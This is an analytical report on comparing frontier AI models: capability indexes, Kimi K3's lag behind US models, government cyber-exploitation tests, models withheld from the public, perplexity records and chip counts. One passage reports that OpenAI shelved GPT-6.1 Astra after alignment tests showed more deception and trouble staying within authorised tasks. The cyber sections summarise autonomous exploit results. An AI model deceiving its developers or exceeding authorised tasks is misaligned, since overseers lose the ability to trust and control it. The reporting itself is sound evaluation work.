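The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids fixed weights. Like CAISI's score, it uses Item Response Theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. CAISI gives each task a difficulty, while ECI works with whole benchmarks and gives each one a difficulty D and a slope α. The slope is a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. A model with capability C should then score

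σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped curve that CAISI also uses. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An invented example shows how this differs from an average. An easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1. One model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, while another scores 85% and 30%. Both average 57.5%, but a simple least-squares fit of the formula puts the first at about 149 and the second at about 151. The hard benchmark has more influence because both models are near the top of the easy benchmark's curve, where a change in capability changes the predicted score less.

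For comparing countries, scaling01 prefers ECI and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. But ECI still requires someone to choose the benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field.

scaling01 calculated the 155.5 score, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, from Epoch AI's first results and some of Moonshot's, because Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3. The tests included competition mathematics, chess puzzles, factual recall and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Only four of the tests were also among Moonshot's 35. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on two of those four, compared with 30 of all 35. Much of the disagreement between ECI and Moonshot's table therefore comes from which tests each includes.

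### The cyber test

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's ability to exploit software flaws, which the other rankings had barely covered. They used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks built on real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. But K3 never reached full code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The 32% score doesn't show this difference, because a model can earn partial credit on many tasks without completing a working attack on any of them.

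The second test was a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 got to the end in one of ten attempts, while the two best public models had done so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems once it has a way in, but it is little evidence of whether K3 can attack well-defended ones.

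K3's strength in ordinary programming had not carried over to exploit development. The evidence is preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the agencies to a few tests and ExploitBench covers only one piece of software. Still, the gap between 0 and 20 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary customer of an American company would be refused more often than the testers were. The published gap in ability is therefore wider than the gap in what an unvetted attacker could get the models to do.

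### Lag and catch-up time

The lag is how long ago the leaders had the capability that a follower has now. Catch-up time is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach what the leaders have now. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose that the leader is G points ahead and gains u points a month, while the follower gains v points a month. Then

lag = G / u and catch-up time = G / v

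scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's public models gain about 18 ECI points a year and Moonshot's about 14. With a gap of eight points, Moonshot's lag would be 5.3 months, but it would need seven months to reach Anthropic's current level. A follower that improves more slowly than the leader needs longer to reach that level than its lag suggests, and by then the leader will have improved further.

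scaling01 estimated that K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. These figures are the ages of the two American models that scored on either side of K3, GPT-5.4 Pro (released on 5 March) and GPT-5.3-Codex (released on 5 February). The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, because K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released twelve days apart.

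With this method, a small change in score can move the lag by months. The interval around K3's ECI score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Going by Epoch AI's published scores, the first American model to reach 153.9 was GPT-5.2 Pro, which would put the lag at about seven months. The first to reach 158.2 was GPT-5.5, which would put it at under three months. A lag of three to seven months therefore fits the evidence better than one of four to five.

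A trend line smooths out these jumps but adds its own assumptions. Lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months on ECI and 2.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, both longer than the lags found by comparing K3 with neighbouring models. K3 was a bigger step than earlier Chinese releases suggested, and a trend line treats part of that step as a fluctuation. The analyst acknowledges that this may underrate K3 if it marks a real change of pace. If the lines are extended into the future, China moves ahead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines never cross on ECI.

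Trend lines also depend on how the scale is spaced. Stretching the top half of the ECI scale would change their slopes but leave every model in the same order, so a comparison with neighbouring models would still place K3 between the same two American ones. Epoch AI argues that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay on capability scales disagrees and compares ECI to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

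The analyst forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners on 7 April. Converting its score from Anthropic's own version of the index gave an ECI of about 161. The trend for all leading Chinese models would reach that score on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's release. The trend for Moonshot alone would reach it on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the release, and the trend for Z.ai a week later. These dates were between five and eight months after K3's announcement.

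The target, Mythos Preview's score, is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, each point takes almost a month, so if the true score were 166, Moonshot would need about four months longer than forecast.

### Averages and snapshots

Published figures on how far China or open-weight models trail answer different questions, even when they sound alike.

| Estimate | Figure | Question it answers |
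|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | How long before K3's announcement had public American models reached its level? |
| scaling01, Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months | How long after its launch will a Chinese model match it on ECI? |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 7 months | How far behind the American frontier have the best Chinese models been, on average, since 2023? |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | How far behind the frontier were the best downloadable models from any country, on average? |
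| Epoch AI, open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months | The same, for 2026 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | On 3 December 2026, how long ago had a public closed model first reached the level of the best downloadable one? |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, while its first estimate of the average gap between open-weight and closed models was only three months. The open-weight gap was smaller, even though the best open-weight models are now Chinese, because some of the strongest in 2024 were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, by Raschka's calculation. The seven-month average covers several years, including periods when Chinese models were much further behind, so it would be a poor estimate of the lag of a model released today.

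The later average gap for open-weight models is four months, or 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* describes as slightly larger than the earlier gap of about 7 points. Both figures are averages of the daily gap over a whole period, so they include the weeks before a new open-weight model arrives, when the best one available is getting old.

Raschka's estimate measures the gap at a single point in time. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed to stay on one scale over time, unlike the firm's main index. He counted the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind. If Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned, the count starts on 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. On the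 main index, K3 had looked about six weeks behind.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot first offered it as a service in late October, 64 days behind when the weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed. Most of the headlines appear on launch day, when a model's lag is at its shortest.

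K3.1 Pro's results are also an early test of the catch-up forecast. It scored above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview. If the two indexes rank these models alike, Moonshot came close to Mythos Preview's general level about six and a half months after that model's launch, two months earlier than the central forecast for the company. General scores can't establish whether K3.1 Pro came equally close in cybersecurity, where K3 had been far behind.

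## Claude Mythos Preview and other models the public cannot test

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can rank only the models they can run. For part of spring 2026, the strongest model was probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which they could not run.

### Fifteen weeks from internal use to general release

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company saw early in training that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

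Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and declined to sell it to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz counts it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so another company with a similar model could have sold it.

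Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June. Anthropic (2026) describes it and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, but the analyst scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model trained on Mythos Preview's outputs. Anthropic soon temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export order.

Anthropic's staff therefore had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and another nine weeks passed before the public could buy anything comparable.

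### What a count of public models got wrong

On 24 February, the best public model on Epoch AI's capability index was OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with 156.2 points. When Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos, but outsiders put it at about 161. By that estimate, an observer who counted only public models would have placed the frontier about 5 points too low.

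The best public score had risen from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to about 158.5 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro), or roughly 1.2 points a month. At that pace, 4.8 points is about four months of progress. The release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March cut the error to about 2.5 points, or two months. The observer would also have named OpenAI as the leader when it was Anthropic.

These figures are uncertain. The low end of the 90% interval for Mythos Preview's score is no higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The version that staff received in February may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April.

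The follower's position depends on when the clock starts. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have reached roughly the general level of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview when Moonshot first offered it on 23 October. The time Moonshot took to get there could be any of these:

| Starting point | Date | Time until K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on sale | 9 June | 136 days (4.5 months) |
| Partners get Mythos Preview | 7 April | 199 days (6.5 months) |
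| Anthropic's staff get an early version | 24 February | 241 days (7.9 months) |

The last row is unfair to Moonshot, because it compares Anthropic's internal date with Moonshot's public one. Moonshot's staff must also have had K3.1 Pro before customers did. A fair comparison needs both delays:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If Anthropic withheld a model for 105 days and Moonshot withheld its equivalent for 30, the public lag would be 75 days too short. If both withheld their models equally long, it would be correct.

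A stronger hidden model does not by itself change the lag of a follower still well below it. Kimi K3's lag of about five months came from a comparison with two weaker OpenAI models. To correct that figure, an analyst would need to know when OpenAI's staff first used those two models, and scaling01 did not have those dates.

Some models never reach the public. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying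 within authorised tasks. Willison noted that GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November.

A model that fails alignment tests can still be highly capable. A thief could also steal the weights of a shelved model, so an assessment of what OpenAI had in September should include GPT-6.1 Astra even though no customer ever used it.

### Do Chinese developers hold models back?

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the Chinese quite possibly "have things privately that are really, really good". He called it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best models. He named no model, test or leak.

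The evidence on the other side is also indirect. scaling01 argues that American developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, which could add about a month to the real gap. scaling01 also argues that American developers were holding back their best models in July because they didn't know what the law would let them release. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 appeared within seven weeks of that argument, which fits the claim that stronger American models were already close to ready. Chinese developers also gain from publishing quickly, since customers and investors judge them by how close they seem to the leaders. DeepSeek's admission that V4 trailed the best models would be odd if the company had a much better model in-house, though DeepSeek may have been comparing only public models.

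Chinese developers almost certainly have some models that outsiders haven't seen, because every developer finishes a model before releasing it. The published evidence suggests that they hold models back for less time than Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. It can't rule out a model built for the Chinese state, which its developer would have no reason to submit for ranking.

### What outsiders can still learn

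System cards, the long reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, are the most detailed source. Outsiders know the February date only because of the one for Mythos Preview. But the developer decides which claims and evidence to include. Anthropic reported that the model's gains were above its earlier trend and attributed them to human research, not to AI assistance. Its best evidence was interviews with the researchers involved. In a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company called this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advance were sensitive.

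Government testers can check some claims independently. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers Mythos Preview, which the institute tested before the restricted release. It measures how long a cyber task can be, in hours of human expert time, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

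The institute later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This version completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Anthropic had announced no new model in between, so anyone tracking releases would have missed the improvement. Government testers can see such changes only if a developer gives them access.

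Staff sometimes disclose things that no formal report contains. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported the post. If McCandlish counted compute the way California's law does, most of the 2026 models fall below the state's threshold. Outsiders cannot verify such a statement, but it is specific enough to embarrass the company if records later contradict it.

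Securities filings are more reliable, because companies face legal penalties for false statements, but they describe a company's finances. Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That figure helps an analyst judge what Anthropic could train in later years, but not which model its staff are using now.

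Independent researchers occasionally see internal results under confidentiality. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a chart of scores for unnamed Anthropic models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that METR could share almost none of the underlying data. Two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and scores within 1.7 points of them, a difference of about three weeks at the recent pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 is visible from its public models alone. On this view, public rankings gave a late but fairly accurate picture of the company's direction.

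### OpenAI publishes its perplexity record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a measure that developers had usually kept secret. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results with the sign reversed:

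log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%. Its log-perplexity is 1.46, and its perplexity is e^1.46, or about 4.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because pretraining works by reducing it.

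OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI expects further large changes in capability at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

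The measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) is useful for tracking unreleased models because developers can calculate it as soon as pre-training ends, before post-training or launch. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure for shared safety standards, but he acknowledged that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

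### Did progress speed up sevenfold?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of public models and leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is large because the earlier period was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. gw's explanation, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is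 right, a longer average is a better guide to the future. The score fell by about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the 0.76 that OpenAI had reached by late 2026, which is roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

Part of the pattern might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

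Capability did not speed up by nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note of 5 December on why the perplexity data break from trend while two capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while working on a problem. The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pre-training improved sharply in 2026, but poor evidence of how far ahead its finished models are.

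### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

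| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

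Kaplan also warns that a developer could lower its reported loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Both objections are to using loss as a binding limit, and they are weaker if outsiders only use it to follow one company's progress over time.

Loss can't show who leads, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code. Readers can compare how fast the two curves fall, but not their levels. Kaplan's capability chart is more informative about who leads. According to 机器之心, it includes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. So in early December, Anthropic's real position was again better than its place in the rankings.

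### Will the gap between internal and public models widen?

Delaney and Acharya argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that it could. They reasoned that once a model can do an AI researcher's work, its developer may gain more by using it in-house than by selling it, and selling it would give rivals the same help. Faster research then produces a better model, which the developer has even more reason to keep in-house. Dangerous capabilities also lengthen testing before release and make a model a more attractive target for thieves and saboteurs.

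Regulation has since given companies another reason for secrecy. After the June export order, Axios suggested that American companies might avoid showing their most capable models for fear of more government intervention.

The gap in capability is roughly the delay multiplied by the pace of progress, so it can grow even if developers don't wait any longer. Anthropic's pace, by scaling01's estimate, is 18 index points a year without Mythos Preview and 25 with it. A 15-week delay would create a gap of about five points at the slower pace and about seven at the faster one.

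Revenue and competition give developers reasons to release their best models. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, and a developer that keeps its best model in-house earns nothing from customers for it. Competition also limits how long a developer can benefit from waiting. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic followed Fable 5 with two stronger public versions within five months. Judging by these releases so far, developers seem unlikely to keep their best models from the public permanently, but delays of several weeks or a few months seem normal.

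That could change if models start doing much of the research that produces their successors, because a model might then be worth more in-house than customers would pay for it. Mythos Preview had not reached that point in April. Anthropic's staff at first credited it with several major research contributions, but the claims did not hold up when the company examined them more closely. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

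## What chip counts reveal about the leading developers

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, but they can estimate how much hardware its developer had available to build it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on 9 September, estimates this for five US developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI had the most hardware at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

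### Why analysts count chips

A developer needs AI chips to train models, to run experiments on how to train them, and to answer customers' requests (inference). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the study period, while methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient. A company is therefore unlikely to stay in the lead for long unless its compute keeps growing.

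Compute is also harder to hide than an algorithm. A new training method can fit in a short file that a few employees have seen, while a million chips need buildings, cooling and about a gigawatt of electricity. The companies that sell and house the chips report much of that business to investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses satellite images to follow individual sites as they grow.

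Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The unit does not account for memory or the speed of connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model works through a long task for a customer. According to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

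### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported this capacity as electrical power, with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert that figure into a number of chips.

OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. An H100 draws about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. So for each Blackwell chip:

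power = (1.48 × 1,453) + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

compute = 1.48 + 2.53 ≈ 4.01 H100-equivalents

That works out to 1,057 watts per H100-equivalent, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.8 million of them. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, or 1,090 watts each. Its count is slightly lower partly because OpenAI also had some older A100 chips, which do less work per watt.

| End of year | OpenAI's power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
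|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 |

OpenAI's electrical power rose about 9.5-fold in two years, while its compute rose about 17-fold. Comparing developers by gigawatts alone therefore underrates those with newer chips.

None of the inputs is certain. Epoch AI's program draws a plausible value for each one, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the middle result, and the published range contains 90% of the results. For OpenAI, the range runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It is unclear whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI puts the chance that it covers the whole site at 10%, in which case the chips would have had considerably less power.

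Spending offers a separate check. Dividing a yearly bill by the price of renting one H100-equivalent for a year gives the number rented. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.95 an hour:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

An estimate based on spending gives OpenAI 1.64 million chips at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate based on power. The two methods agreed less well a year earlier, when the spending estimate was 506,000 chips and the power estimate was 384,000.

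### How the five compare

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
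| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | company statements, filings and satellite images |

Anthropic's figure is based on the memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts and was short of compute (Quartz, 2026). That would be 74% of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the custom chips it rents from Amazon and Google. Some physical evidence suggests that the memo was roughly right. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

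The estimate for DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running. Its finance chief said about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total, which comes to 1.58 million. A one-third share would be about 1.1 million and a two-thirds share about 2.3 million, so the data don't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

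Meta's lab has the same problem, because Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split "vibe-sy".

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, since most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX's filings don't give their capacity at the end of 2025, but satellite evidence suggested that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. A later run of Epoch AI's model estimated that SpaceXAI had 635,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the figure in the table.

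The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running. By those estimates, the five had 38% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI alone had 11%. If installation takes six months instead of three, only 12 million were running and the five had closer to half. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, image and video generation, smaller developers and companies running open-weight models.

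These figures were a year old in December 2026 but were still the latest comparable ones. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. The order in the table may already have changed.

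### Chips owned, rented and used

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX. SpaceX still owns the chips, so they belong in its total if chips are counted by owner, but in Anthropic's if they are counted by user. The chips stayed in place, but SpaceXAI lost nearly half as much compute as it had used at the end of 2025.

The two counts produce very different rankings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google holding about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on the chips their parent companies allocate to them.

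OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips and data centres because buying them would cost far more than either company could pay up front. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The companies leasing to Anthropic can borrow against its promise to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes that big investors seem willing to lend on those terms, at least when a more established company, such as a chip supplier, takes on part of the risk.

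Renting also carries risks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. Rented capacity can also disappear quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that the SpaceX agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

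An analyst needs chip counts by user to know who could train the next leading model. If a government wants records on very large customers, it needs counts by owner, because a few companies own most of the chips.

### Does more compute mean a better model?

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5's lead was small but probably real, because its score of 150 is just above 149.4, the top of the 90% range for Grok 4's score.

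The compute figures are less certain than the scores. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. It based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions, drawn from vague public statements, about how far xAI had scaled up. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports one of these statements, in which xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. When other evidence is lacking, Epoch AI usually infers compute from test scores, but it doesn't do this for reasoning models such as Grok 4. Still, GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than Grok 4. For the order to be reversed, Grok 4's estimate would have to be almost three times too high and GPT-5's almost three times too low.

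The size of a training run can't reliably rank two models from different companies, even when the models come out a month apart. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage.

OpenAI had more compute than xAI and built the better model, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than Grok 4's. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents and xAI had 203,000. Grok 4's training run would have occupied all of xAI's chips for about 50 days. GPT-5's would have occupied all of OpenAI's for three and a half, if both companies got the same amount of work from each chip. That left OpenAI with far more capacity for everything else. Most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10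 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and its spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI presumably learned from some of those experiments how to train GPT-5 with so little compute.

Total compute is a somewhat better guide to which developers are in contention. The three with the most at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the best models they released late that year scored within about four points of one another on Epoch AI's index. But total compute doesn't show how the three rank. Anthropic probably had the strongest model in the world by late February 2026, though it had an estimated two-thirds of OpenAI's compute two months earlier. Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was still outside the top four in November 2026.

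Differences in efficiency are large enough to explain this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute developers needed to reach the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61. By comparison, the largest of the five fleets was less than three times the size of the smallest.

### Research chips and customers' chips

A developer that uses most of its chips to serve customers has fewer left for building its next model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

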